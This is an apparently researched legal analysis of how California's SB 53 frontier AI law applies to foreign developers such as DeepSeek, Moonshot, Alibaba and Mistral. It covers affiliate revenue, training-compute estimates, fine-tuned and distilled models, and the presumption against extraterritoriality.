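High-Flyer's revenue should probably be added to DeepSeek's. If High-Flyer owns DeepSeek, as Fortune reports, it is DeepSeek's parent. If Liang controls both companies, they are under common control. They would be unconnected for SB 53's purposes only if Liang controlled DeepSeek but not High-Flyer. He founded High-Flyer with two classmates, and the Straits Times article does not give his share of it. Being a founder or an executive is not control in itself. But CIW describes High-Flyer as Liang's fund and says it paid for all of DeepSeek's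 work before the 2026 fundraising, which suggests he has a good deal of power at High-Flyer.

An outsider has to estimate how much revenue that adds. Catenaa, a minor news site, reports that High-Flyer manages about $10 billion and returned 56.6% in 2025. Neither number is revenue, because a fund manager mostly earns fees, while the investment gains belong to its clients. The estimates below assume, for illustration, that High-Flyer charges 1% of the money it manages and 20% of the gains. Its actual terms may differ.

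| Assumptions | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 billion at the end of the year after a 56.6% return, all of it paying fees | About $820 million |
| The same, but half of the money belongs to High-Flyer or its staff and pays no fees | About $410 million |
| $10 billion at the start of the year, a 10% return, all of it paying fees | About $300 million |

High-Flyer's revenue alone could therefore have put DeepSeek over the $500 million threshold for 2026, but this is far from certain, and an ordinary year in the markets could bring it back below. DeepSeek's own sales would also count, though they may be modest, since Fortune reports that its managers have told investors that research comes before short-term commercialisation.

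The Attorney General could also try to treat the funds that High-Flyer manages as affiliates, because High-Flyer decides how they invest. Counting their trading gains would add billions of dollars. But most of that money presumably belongs to clients, who have no reason to spend it on DeepSeek's safety work.

The calculation is an odd measure of DeepSeek's resources. DeepSeek has raised more than $20 billion in 2026, and its latest fundraising valued it at $86 billion, but none of this is revenue. Without the revenue of High-Flyer, its founder's other business, DeepSeek might still fall below the threshold. Whether it counts as a large frontier developer could therefore depend on High-Flyer's revenue that year.

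### Mistral, Moonshot and their minority investors

ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, bought about 11% of the French developer Mistral in September 2025 and took an advisory seat on its strategic committee. ASML's 2024 sales of €28.3 billion would by themselves put Mistral over the revenue threshold if ASML controlled it, but it almost certainly doesn't. The stake and the seat give ASML some influence, but other people run Mistral. Only the banking law's presumption of control at 10% suggests otherwise, and ASML could rebut it by showing who makes the decisions.

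The Chinese start-up Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, is a closer case. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had acquired about 36% of the company, though later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. A 36% holder would not have control under a majority test, but would automatically have it under the banking law's 25% test. Under the practical test, control depends on how many votes the founders kept, who appoints the directors and what decisions Alibaba can force. Alibaba sells competing models, which is some reason to think it isn't directing Moonshot's, but only the shareholder agreements could settle the question.

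SB 53 counts all of Alibaba's revenue toward Moonshot's total if Alibaba controls Moonshot and none of it otherwise, rather than a share proportional to Alibaba's stake. A small change in a shareholder agreement could therefore change Moonshot's total by more than $100 billion. Once a start-up earns $500 million from its own customers, its investors' revenue no longer affects whether it meets this test.

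### State-owned laboratories

A state-owned company is a corporation like any other, and its own revenue counts. State-owned China Telecom, which has trained language models, passes the threshold on its telephone business alone. It is much harder to classify a government research institute with few sales, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models.

The first difficulty is whether a government is a "person", a word SB 53 doesn't define. The lists in the privacy and banking laws include corporations, associations and other organisations, but not governments. SB 53 refers to the "federal government" and "governmental entities" by name, which suggests that "person" doesn't include them. But the US Supreme Court held in Pfizer v. Government of India (1978) that a foreign government is a "person" entitled to sue under federal antitrust law, so the word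 can include governments.

Even if a government is a person, it is unclear what its "annual gross revenues" are. Governments call taxes revenue, and counting them would put nearly every state-owned laboratory in the upper tier, but the phrase more naturally describes a business's income. It is also unclear whether an institute's own funding counts, because non-profit accounts often list grants as revenue, but few people would call a government department's budget revenue.

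SB 53 covers affiliates "under common control", and that phrase does not require the common controller to be a person. If one government directs both a laboratory and an oil company, the oil company's sales could count even if the government's taxes do not. This is probably the better reading where the government actually runs both. Where a state-owned company makes its own commercial decisions, it makes more sense to treat that company as the top of its own group. European merger law makes a similar distinction, based on whether a state-owned company has independent power of decision.

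If any sign of state influence counted as control, a private laboratory could be linked to an entire public sector. China's state AI fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek at a valuation above $50 billion, which would be roughly 0.3% of the company. CIW tells firms dealing with DeepSeek to treat Beijing as a counterparty alongside Liang. A voting stake that small is poor evidence of legal control, though CIW's advice may be sensible for business. The Attorney General would need to show that officials actually direct the company.

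### What the affiliate rule prevents, and what it costs

Without the affiliate rule, a large company could avoid the duties for large frontier developers by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary that sells nothing. Under the July 2025 version of the revenue test, which ignored affiliates, Alibaba could have done this by training Qwen in one company and selling access through another. The rule also stops a group from avoiding those duties by dividing its sales among ten companies that each earn $400 million.

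A practical test of control also makes it harder for a parent company to exclude its revenue by reducing its stake. Under a majority-ownership test, a parent could cut its stake to 49%, keep the right to run the laboratory by contract, and its revenue would not be counted.

The drawback of counting an owner's revenue is that a small laboratory with a rich owner must carry the same duties as a technology giant. This is a limited problem because a rich owner is the most likely source of money for a laboratory that can afford to train a frontier model without customers.

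The rule fits investment firms less well. A private equity firm may control forty unrelated companies, and an AI laboratory that it buys becomes an affiliate of all of them. If one of those companies is a chain of dental clinics, its revenue counts toward the laboratory's total, but the chain has no reason to pay for the laboratory's risk assessments, and its lenders may forbid it from doing so.

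The laboratory may also be unable to calculate the combined revenue, because it may have no right to see the accounts of its owner's other businesses, especially if the owner is a private individual. The Oslo laboratory would need the shipping line's revenue figures for the year by 1 January, and enough information about the magnate's dealings with the hotel chain to judge whether her 20% stake amounts to control.

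## Which foreign developers have trained a model large enough to be covered?

Probably no foreign developer has trained a model large enough to be covered, based on public evidence up to November 2026. The best-documented foreign models used about a tenth of the 10^26-operation threshold or less. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is much bigger but still seems to fall well short, though the available figures are not conclusive. ByteDance is the hardest company to judge because it has the money to train such a model and says little about how it trains its best ones.

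A company that has never trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53, not even the baseline ones, however high its revenue. Alibaba seems to be in roughly this position. Its revenue is many times the law's threshold, but its largest model with a published compute estimate used about 15% of the necessary compute.

### Estimating a model's training compute

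Researchers usually estimate training compute from two numbers. One is the count of active parameters, meaning the weights a model uses to process each piece of text. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which divide their weights into groups and use only a few groups at a time, so the active count can be a small fraction of the total. The other is the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments in the training data. The rule is:

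operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

When a model processes a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per active weight for each token.

Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. Training on each token therefore takes about 294 billion operations. Pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text, would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

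*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a model with the same 49 billion active parameters as Mistral's Large 4. V4-Pro was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. At six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 9.4 × 10^24 operations, or 9% of the threshold. If Mistral used a similar amount of data, training Large 4 took about as many operations.

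The rule is rough but usually close enough. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, from which the rule estimates 3.0 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, estimates 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version with more training. Even the higher figure is only about 4% of the threshold, so an error of that size doesn't change whether the model crosses it.

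### Adding fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The total that the statute counts includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per active weight for each token, and learning from it takes another six. Developers rarely publish how many tokens this stage involved.

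The missing figure for V4-Pro's later training hardly affects whether the model is large enough to be covered. To reach 10^26 operations, V4-Pro would have needed later training more than nine times as large as its pre-training. *DeepSeek V4*, a technical summary on a personal website, puts the later training of DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, at more than 10% of its pre-training cost.

It is less clear whether Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the threshold. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, reports that the model has 104.2 billion active parameters. At that size, pre-training alone would reach the threshold at about 160 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used 32 trillion, as DeepSeek did, pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about a fifth of the threshold.

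According to the same commentary, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual machines in which a model can practise tasks, across training and evaluation. If the model produced 100,000 tokens in each one and learned from all of them, reinforcement learning would add about 4 × 10^24 operations. At a million tokens each, the most K3 can handle at once, it would add about 4 × 10^25, bringing the total to roughly 6 × 10^25. These token counts are guesses, and K3 may also have had training that used no sandboxes. But the model would exceed the threshold only under fairly extreme assumptions.

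### Estimates for foreign models

In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53's threshold would not capture DeepSeek's latest models. Outside analysts estimated at the time that only a few models exceeded it, including some from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek has since more than doubled its training compute, from Epoch's estimate of 3.6 × 10^24 for V3.1 to the figure above for V4-Pro. That compute would need to grow another tenfold to reach the threshold of 10^26.

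Korea and the Gulf states have their own large models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that the Korean company SK Telecom developed as part of a government programme, with a training schedule of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A B200 can do at most about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit format common in AI training. Running at that speed without pause, the chips would have done about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, which is below SB 53's threshold of 10^26. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers the newest models in a series from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. The largest has about 24 billion active parameters and would need roughly 700 trillion tokens of training to reach the threshold.

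The table puts the figures together. Where a developer's token count is unknown, the estimate assumes 32 trillion and covers pre-training only.

| Developer | Model | Estimated operations | Share of 10^26 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% | Epoch AI, "speculative" |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, 2026 | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9% | Published parameters and tokens; pre-training only |
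| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% | Epoch AI, "likely" |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | About 2 × 10^25 | 20% | Assumed tokens |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-4.6, September 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4% | Epoch AI, "likely" |
| Mistral | Large 4 | About 9 × 10^24 | 9% | Assumed tokens |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2, 2026 | Below 1.4 × 10^25 | Below 14% | Chips and days, at peak speed |
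| MBZUAI | K2-Horizon, largest model, 2026 | About 5 × 10^24 | 5% | Assumed tokens |

Several of these entries are old for this field. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, but Epoch AI marks its entry for the model as unverified and gives no compute figure. Alibaba has also released newer Qwen models than the one in the table. No widely cited estimate of training compute exists for the current flagship models of ByteDance or Xiaomi, the phone maker that develops the MiMo models. Japanese developers have mostly trained smaller models, and none is publicly known to be near the threshold.

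A shortage of chips is one reason to doubt that an undisclosed Chinese model is far above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Fortune (2026) quotes Moonshot's president as saying the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

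This evidence is weaker for the biggest Chinese companies. Ten thousand high-end chips running at realistic speeds could perform more than 10^26 operations in less than a year, and ByteDance and Alibaba almost certainly have more chips than that. Whether they train a model this large would depend on their priorities. If a foreign company crosses the threshold soon, it will probably be one of these two, and both already meet the revenue test.

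SB 53 defines a "frontier model" by the amount of computation used to train it, so a model can compete with the best in the world without meeting the definition. The low compute figures therefore don't mean that these models are weak. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) put K3 about four to five months behind the best American models on a broad index of capabilities. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that the model gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as K2 did. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model performs on a par with V4-Pro while using about a third as many active parameters (at most 16 billion).

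### Compute that another company spent on the base model

Many developers begin with someone else's model. Fortune reports that the American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent. Foreign companies also often fine-tune American models. If a company in Lyon fine-tunes a model that was originally trained with more than 10^26 operations, the company might seem to have trained a frontier model, even if its fine-tuning used only a tiny fraction of that number.

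The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the model and the developer separately. A model's total computing power includes "the original training run" and any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The original run counts no matter who paid for it, so the Lyon model is probably a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. The Lyon company used very little, so it probably isn't a frontier developer.

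The Attorney General could answer that the developer definition takes its "technical specifications" from the model definition, which counts the original run. On that argument, anyone who builds on a base model has "used" the compute that went into it. This reading is possible, particularly since the act calls for a liberal construction, but it strains the ordinary meaning of "used", because people don't normally say that a company used computing power that someone else consumed a year before.

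| Who spent the compute | Is the result a frontier model? | Is the foreign company a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Another company used 3 × 10^26; the foreign company adds 10^24 | Yes | Probably not |
| Another company used 8 × 10^25; the foreign company adds 4 × 10^25 | Yes, at 1.2 × 10^26 | Probably not |
| The foreign company spent both the 8 × 10^25 and the 4 × 10^25 | Yes, at 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
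| Another company used 8 × 10^25; the foreign company adds 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes, at 1.9 × 10^26 | Yes |

The second row has an awkward result, a frontier model with no frontier developer, because neither company used enough compute by itself. A court that disliked this gap might prefer the Attorney General's reading.

But that reading would cover a great many people. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China. If a future open Qwen model passed 10^26 operations, everyone who fine-tuned it would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report when releasing the result. Since the Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, leaving the gap seems less bad than adopting that reading.

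Corporate groups could exploit the gap more deliberately by splitting training between subsidiaries. The statute adds affiliates' revenue together but has no provision for adding their compute. One subsidiary could pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and hand it to a second for another 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. If the parent company planned and directed the project, then it arguably initiated the training and intended to use all of the compute. Otherwise, the group might avoid coverage.

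A developer can ask an American system millions of questions and train a new model on the answers, a method called distillation. This doesn't count as modifying the American model, because the new model doesn't start from the American model's weights, so the American company's training compute doesn't count toward the new model. It is less clear whether the developer must count the operations that produced the answers, because the definition mentions training runs and modifications but not data preparation.

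### When an intention is enough

A company's intention to use 10^26 operations counts only once it has "initiated the training" of the model, so buying chips, hiring researchers or announcing a plan is not enough.

A foreign company that starts a training run on 1 March and expects it to take 1.5 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer that day, although it has used almost no computing power. If it instead plans a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and decides in July to add 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, before its total passes the threshold of 10^26.

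The words about initiating and intending would have almost no effect if a model had to be finished before it counted as a frontier model. Courts try to avoid readings like that, though a strict reader could object that the definition covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

The statute is unclear about training runs that fail. If a company starts a run meant to reach 1.5 × 10^26 operations and gives up at 6 × 10^25, it initiated the training, but it no longer intends to finish and never produced a frontier model. The better view is that it stops being a frontier developer. A company that completes such a model remains a frontier developer even if it later deletes the weights, because it still "has trained" one.

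How much compute a developer intends to use should be fairly easy to determine inside the company. Developers plan large runs in advance because mistakes are expensive, and their compute budgets would show what they intended. SK Telecom's team, for example, calculated a fixed compute budget from its chips and schedule and designed A.X K2 to fit it. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict, since a team may continue for as long as the model improves.

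### How outsiders could know

SB 53 doesn't require any developer to disclose its training compute, even in a transparency report, and a company that considers itself below the threshold doesn't have to explain why.

Training compute is easiest to check for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and see from the files how many are active. Outsiders still rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. For a closed model such as Qwen3-Max, they may know neither the parameter count nor the token count, which helps explain why Epoch calls its estimate for that model "speculative" and its estimate for the open DeepSeek-V3.1 "confident".

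The number of chips, their speed and the days they ran also limit how many operations they could have done, as with A.X K2. Company accounts can help too. Epoch AI compares what MiniMax and Zhipu reported spending on compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released about a quarter later. Spending can rule out a very large run, but it can't prove one, because companies also spend on experiments and failed attempts.

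These methods work well for a model at 5% of the threshold, since even a large error would leave it far below the line. They would be unreliable for a model at 90%, because a month of undisclosed reinforcement learning could push it over.

### The Department of Technology's review

The Department of Technology must make annual recommendations on the definitions, with the first due by 1 January 2027. According to a California Assembly analysis, these recommendations replaced a proposal to let the Attorney General adjust the definitions.

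The department has to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, industry and others. Three further criteria concern how the definitions work in practice:

- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it;
- how simple that determination is; and
- whether people other than the developer can verify it.

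A compute threshold does well on the first criterion because developers budget for compute before they begin training. Compute is fairly simple to calculate for pre-training, but less so when the total includes reinforcement learning and a borrowed base model. Its main weakness is that it is hard to verify, which matters most for foreign developers of closed models. Requiring developers to disclose training compute would help, but the department's task is to recommend changes to definitions, and a disclosure requirement would need a separate amendment.

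The California Department of Technology collected comments through an online form and said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. It also planned information sessions and reserved the right to publish comments with the commenters' names. Its page on the review has no draft recommendations, and the state register California Agency Reports listed no completed report in August 2026.

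*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices California faces early in implementation. Ziosi and colleagues expect those choices to shape how the state manages risks for years. However, state agencies can only advise on the thresholds themselves.

### Proposals to change the threshold

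One proposal would raise the compute threshold as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* quotes a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Epoch AI concludes that any compute threshold must either rise over time or cover a large number of models. A higher threshold would keep the law focused on frontier models, but it would also leave foreign developers further from being covered while their models improve.

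The opposite concern is that the 10^26 threshold is already too high. Singer and Phillips-Robins warned in 2025 that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below it. They noted that US government tests had found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American ones. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

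A test based on capabilities would deal with this more directly. Outsiders could examine any released model, and Kimi K3 might well qualify. But developers would learn that the law covered them only after training the model, which conflicts with the aim of determining coverage early. The state would also have to choose the capability tests and keep them current.

California could instead lower the threshold to 10^25, the figure the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models with systemic risk. That would cover several foreign models. Qwen3-Max would exceed the threshold if Epoch's estimate is right. Kimi K3 would exceed it if trained on 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot used for K2. V4-Pro would just exceed it if DeepSeek's later training added a tenth to the total.

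The lower figure would also cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25 operations. That fits poorly with the department's instruction to keep "frontier model" at the frontier. The lower figure would affect Alibaba immediately, because the company already has the revenue of a large frontier developer and seems to fall short of the definition only on compute.

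## Does the duty to publish a framework depend on where a model is trained or sold?

Read literally, SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework regardless of where they train or sell their models. Alibaba already meets the revenue threshold, so under this reading it would have to publish a framework if it trained a model above the compute threshold, even if it used the model only in its own offices in Hangzhou.

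A California court would probably not reach that result. The state's courts presume that the Legislature is making law only for California unless it indicates otherwise, and SB 53 contains very little to indicate otherwise. A foreign developer probably has to publish a framework only if its frontier models have some real connection with the state, such as customers there. No court appears to have decided the question.

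### What the wording requires

A large frontier developer must publish a framework whether or not it releases a model. The framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception for unreleased models or models sold only abroad.

Lawmakers had a reason to apply the duty before a model is released. In its September 2025 analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment". Staff were discussing the summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services, but the point applies equally to the framework.

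Law firms have sometimes wrongly tied the duty to publish a framework to a model's deployment. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written before the governor signed the bill, tells companies to publish frameworks before or when they deploy a model, but that timing applies to the transparency report. A developer that followed this advice could use a powerful model internally for a year and wrongly believe that it did not yet have to publish a framework.

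The duty to publish a transparency report does depend on a release, but the release can happen anywhere. A company in Osaka deploys its model when it first gives an outside customer access, even if that customer is also in Osaka.

The duty to report incidents is just as broad. It covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the deaths or damage can occur in any country. If a Japanese developer lost control of a model and someone in Japan died, the company would have 15 days under the literal wording to inform California's emergency office, even if the model had never left Japan. Few legislators probably had this in mind.

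### Two earlier AI laws that mention California

The Legislature passed two other AI transparency laws in 2024, and both cover only systems available in California. AB 2013, the law on training data, applies to systems that Californians can use. SB 942 requires large providers of generative AI to help people detect AI-made images, video and audio. It covers systems that have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible within the state's geographic boundaries.

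A Korean company that offers an image generator only to users in Korea is outside both of those laws on their plain terms. If the company also met SB 53's compute and revenue tests, it would have to argue that SB 53 does not apply to it.

The Attorney General could argue that the Legislature knew how to limit an AI law to products available in California and chose not to do so in SB 53. A foreign developer could answer that courts read a limit into a statute when it is silent, so silence alone can't remove that limit. The Legislature can extend a law's reach explicitly. A California law on non-compete agreements, in force since January 2024, applies "regardless of where and when the contract was signed" (Mayer Brown, *Does California Employment Law Follow Workers Across State Lines?*, 2026), but SB 53 has no such phrase.

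The drafters may also have left the phrase about availability to Californians out of SB 53 for a reason unrelated to foreign companies. AB 2013 and SB 942 regulate products that the public can use, whereas the framework duty also covers models that the developer never releases. If the drafters had copied the phrase, a laboratory in San Francisco could have avoided the duty by keeping its most dangerous model in-house.

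### How lawyers and analysts describe the act's reach

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* contrasts SB 53 with New York's law, which is limited to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Because SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, the firm concludes it "may have extraterritorial application".

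In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), Baker Botts starts from the same omission but makes a more modest prediction. The firm expects California to pursue companies "selling their AI products in the state", as it does under other laws when a business has sufficient contacts there. This prediction concerns enforcement and leaves open what duties a company without Californian customers has.

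Singer and Phillips-Robins write that developers must publish information each time they "release a new frontier model in California". The words "in California" are not in the statute. A court could read a similar limit into it, so they may still describe how the law will work in practice, but a foreign company shouldn't treat them as statutory text.

None of the three discusses the presumption against extraterritoriality, which is likely to decide the matter.

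### The presumption against extraterritoriality

In the leading early case, a salmon company with its main office in San Francisco hired Oscar Anderson there for the 1914 season and sent him to Alaska, where he was injured. A state commission awarded him compensation under a California law that did not specify where an injury had to happen.

In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the California Supreme Court annulled the award. The court assumed that the Legislature had the power to cover injuries outside the state but presumed that it had not done so. To overcome that presumption, an intention to cover them had to be "clearly expressed or reasonably to be inferred" from the act's language, purpose, subject matter or history.

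The court explained that the compensation law "operates upon a status", that of employer and employee. SB 53's framework duty also follows from a status, and neither law's text specifies where it applies. Anderson lost his award even though his employer had a far stronger link to California than most foreign AI developers do, so a status-based duty does not automatically follow a company everywhere.

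The Attorney General could point out that SB 53, unlike the old compensation law, displaces no foreign law, because its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws. A French developer can publish one document that satisfies both California and the European Union. Compensation under the old law replaced every other liability of the employer, so applying it in Alaska would have interfered with Alaska's power to make its own rules. The court treated this as a strong sign that the Legislature meant to cover only injuries in California.

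The Legislature had amended the compensation law in 1915 to cover some injuries outside the state, which the court took as a sign that the original law did not. In a 1935 case available on FindLaw, the US Supreme Court upheld a California award under the amended law to a man hired in San Francisco for cannery work in Alaska. The Legislature could likewise state that SB 53 covers developers with little connection to California, subject to constitutional limits.

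In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), investors alleged that false statements made in California had inflated a company's share price. The California Supreme Court held that buyers in other states could also sue under California's securities law. The presumption against extraterritoriality did not bar their claims, because the wrongful conduct had taken place in California. A foreign developer that runs its model from California therefore can't rely on the presumption merely because its customers are in Asia.

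In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the same court considered claims by instructors who lived in other states and sometimes taught in California, where Oracle was then based. The court held that California's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in the state. But it refused to apply the state's unfair competition law to unpaid overtime for work elsewhere, even though Oracle had decided in California that the instructors weren't entitled to overtime. The court reasoned that only the failure to pay them was unlawful, not the decision itself.

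The modern approach comes from two airline cases. Pilots and flight attendants who lived in California but worked mostly in airspace outside the state wanted pay statements that met California's rules. In *Ward v. United Airlines, Inc.* (2020), Justice Kruger wrote for a unanimous court that the presumption alone could not settle such a dispute, because the work was partly inside the state and partly outside it. A court should ask "what kinds of California connections will suffice" for the particular statute.

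The pay statement law had no geographic wording, so the court looked at its purpose. The law helps workers check that their employers have paid them correctly, so the court inferred that the place of work mattered most. It applied the law to people who do most of their work in California, and to people who don't do most of their work in any one state but have their base of operations in California.

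The companion case, *Oman v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (Kruger, 2020), concerned claims by flight attendants who worked mainly outside California. According to Mayer Brown, the court held that the pay statement law generally does not cover people who work in the state only occasionally, for less than a day at a time.

### Where a failure to publish happens

If the presumption concerns conduct outside California, it would help to know where a company's failure to post a framework on its website takes place. That is hard to say, because the managers who should have approved the framework may be in Seoul and the web server in Singapore, while people everywhere, including in California, are unable to read it.

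It is not sensible to say that a failure to publish happens wherever someone might have read the page, or that it happens only where the compliance staff work. Under the first rule, every unpublished framework in the world would be a failure in California, and the presumption would have no effect on any duty to post information online. Under the second, a San Francisco laboratory could move its few compliance staff to Nevada and claim that its failure took place there.

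The employment cases suggest identifying the unlawful act before asking where it occurred. In *Sullivan*, the unlawful act was the failure to pay. In *Saberin v. Alation*, a July 2026 Court of Appeal case, it was the decision to dismiss a man in Utah because of an arrest, and the court asked where the employer had made that decision.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to implement and comply with its framework as well as publish it, so the duty affects how a Korean developer's engineers in Seoul test a model, guard its weights and approve its release. Almost all of this work happens in Korea. A Korean developer resisting the duty has reason to stress this, because a California rule about security in a Korean data centre looks far more extraterritorial than a rule about publishing a document.

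The Attorney General could correctly reply that California lets the company choose its own safeguards, which makes the intrusion milder. But the company faces a penalty for each failure to follow the safeguards it has published.

Developers must send summaries of their internal risk assessments to an office in California, which seems to tie this duty to the state more closely than the duty to publish a framework. But the office's location isn't enough to show that a failure to send a summary occurs in California, because any state could then regulate the whole world by requiring everyone to file a form there.

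Asking where the omission occurred does little to settle the issue, so a court would do better to ask Kruger's question of which connections with California should trigger the duty.

### The connection a court would probably require

The best clue is the act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers risks arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A court could ask whether the company does any of these things in California.

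This test comes from the text and gives sensible results. It covers a laboratory in San Francisco that never releases its model, and a company in Seoul that sells access in Los Angeles. It also covers a foreign company that rents a Californian data centre to train its model, even if all its customers are elsewhere. It does not cover a company that does none of these things in the state.

The Attorney General might prefer a test based on possible harm. A model trained in Seoul could help someone make a pathogen that spreads to California, so the state has an interest in how its developer manages that risk. But the same is true of any sufficiently dangerous model anywhere, so every developer of such a model would meet the test, and the presumption against extraterritoriality would have no effect.

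California's privacy and climate laws use a test based on doing business in the state, but SB 53 doesn't use that phrase. Such a test could cover a Korean phone maker that trains a frontier model and uses it only in Seoul, just because it sells phones in Fresno, even though those sales have nothing to do with the model's risks. *Saberin* gives some support for requiring a closer connection, since the employer in that case won even though it was headquartered in California.

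California's duty to publish a framework should not be limited to companies that do most of their development there. That much narrower test would exempt even a foreign company that earned most of its revenue from Californians, which can't be what the Legislature wanted. A foreign developer might base the test on the pay statement cases, since a framework, like a pay statement, is a single document meant to cover everything. Kruger reasoned that the Legislature would not want a worker to receive ten statements under ten states' laws. But a developer can usually write one framework that satisfies several governments.

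The act's commercial purpose is a reason to cover foreign companies that sell in California. In a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, Anthropic argued that without such a law, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". A foreign rival that sold to the same customers without publishing anything would undermine that aim much more than one that sold only in Indonesia.

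### What "liberally construed" adds

Section 5(b) requires courts to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". This helps the Attorney General in close cases, such as a foreign company whose model Californians can download but not buy, but it helps little when a developer has no connection with the state.

*Ward* shows how much such a rule can matter. California courts already read wage laws liberally in favour of workers, and Kruger relied on this when she rejected the airline's narrow test, which would have left many transport workers without the protection of any state. But she also had better evidence in the history of the 1943 law, which showed that railroad employees had inspired it. The Legislature therefore plainly had people who crossed state lines in mind.

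Nothing comparable is known about SB 53 and foreign developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis uses the compute and revenue tests to explain who will have to comply, and doesn't discuss location. A court would also need to know the act's purposes before it could follow the instruction to read the act liberally, and the Legislature's findings mention informing policymakers and the public but not laboratories abroad. Under *Ward*, a court needs an "affirmative indication" before it applies a law beyond the state's borders, and a general instruction to read the act liberally is poor evidence of one.

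Three provisions suggest that the drafters had developers in the United States in mind. The redaction clause makes no allowance for foreign secrecy laws. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, but GovBuddy's copy of the act contains no such option for foreign rules, so incident reports to European regulators do not count toward compliance. The employee protections cover disclosures to "a federal authority" but not to a foreign regulator.

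The California Supreme Court gave some weight to similar evidence in 1916, noting that neighbouring provisions of the compensation law were limited to California. Here the evidence is modest, and one provision counts against it. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death must warn an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction", which could be the Korean police if the danger is in Seoul.

### Four foreign developers

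The table shows how the literal wording and the connection test apply to four hypothetical companies. Each has trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue last year.

| Developer | Literal wording | If a court requires a connection with California |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul: sells access to its model to Californians | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report |
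| Hangzhou: publishes its weights for anyone to download | Framework and transparency report | Probably both |
| Tokyo: has staff or servers in California but sells only in Japan | Framework and transparency report | Framework if they develop, store, use or deploy the model there; report only if the release reaches or comes from California |
| Riyadh: has no link to California and sells only in the Gulf | Framework and transparency report | Neither |

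The Seoul company has no good territorial argument. It chose to serve Californians, and the act's wording and purpose both cover that. Baker Botts also expects the state to take action in this situation.

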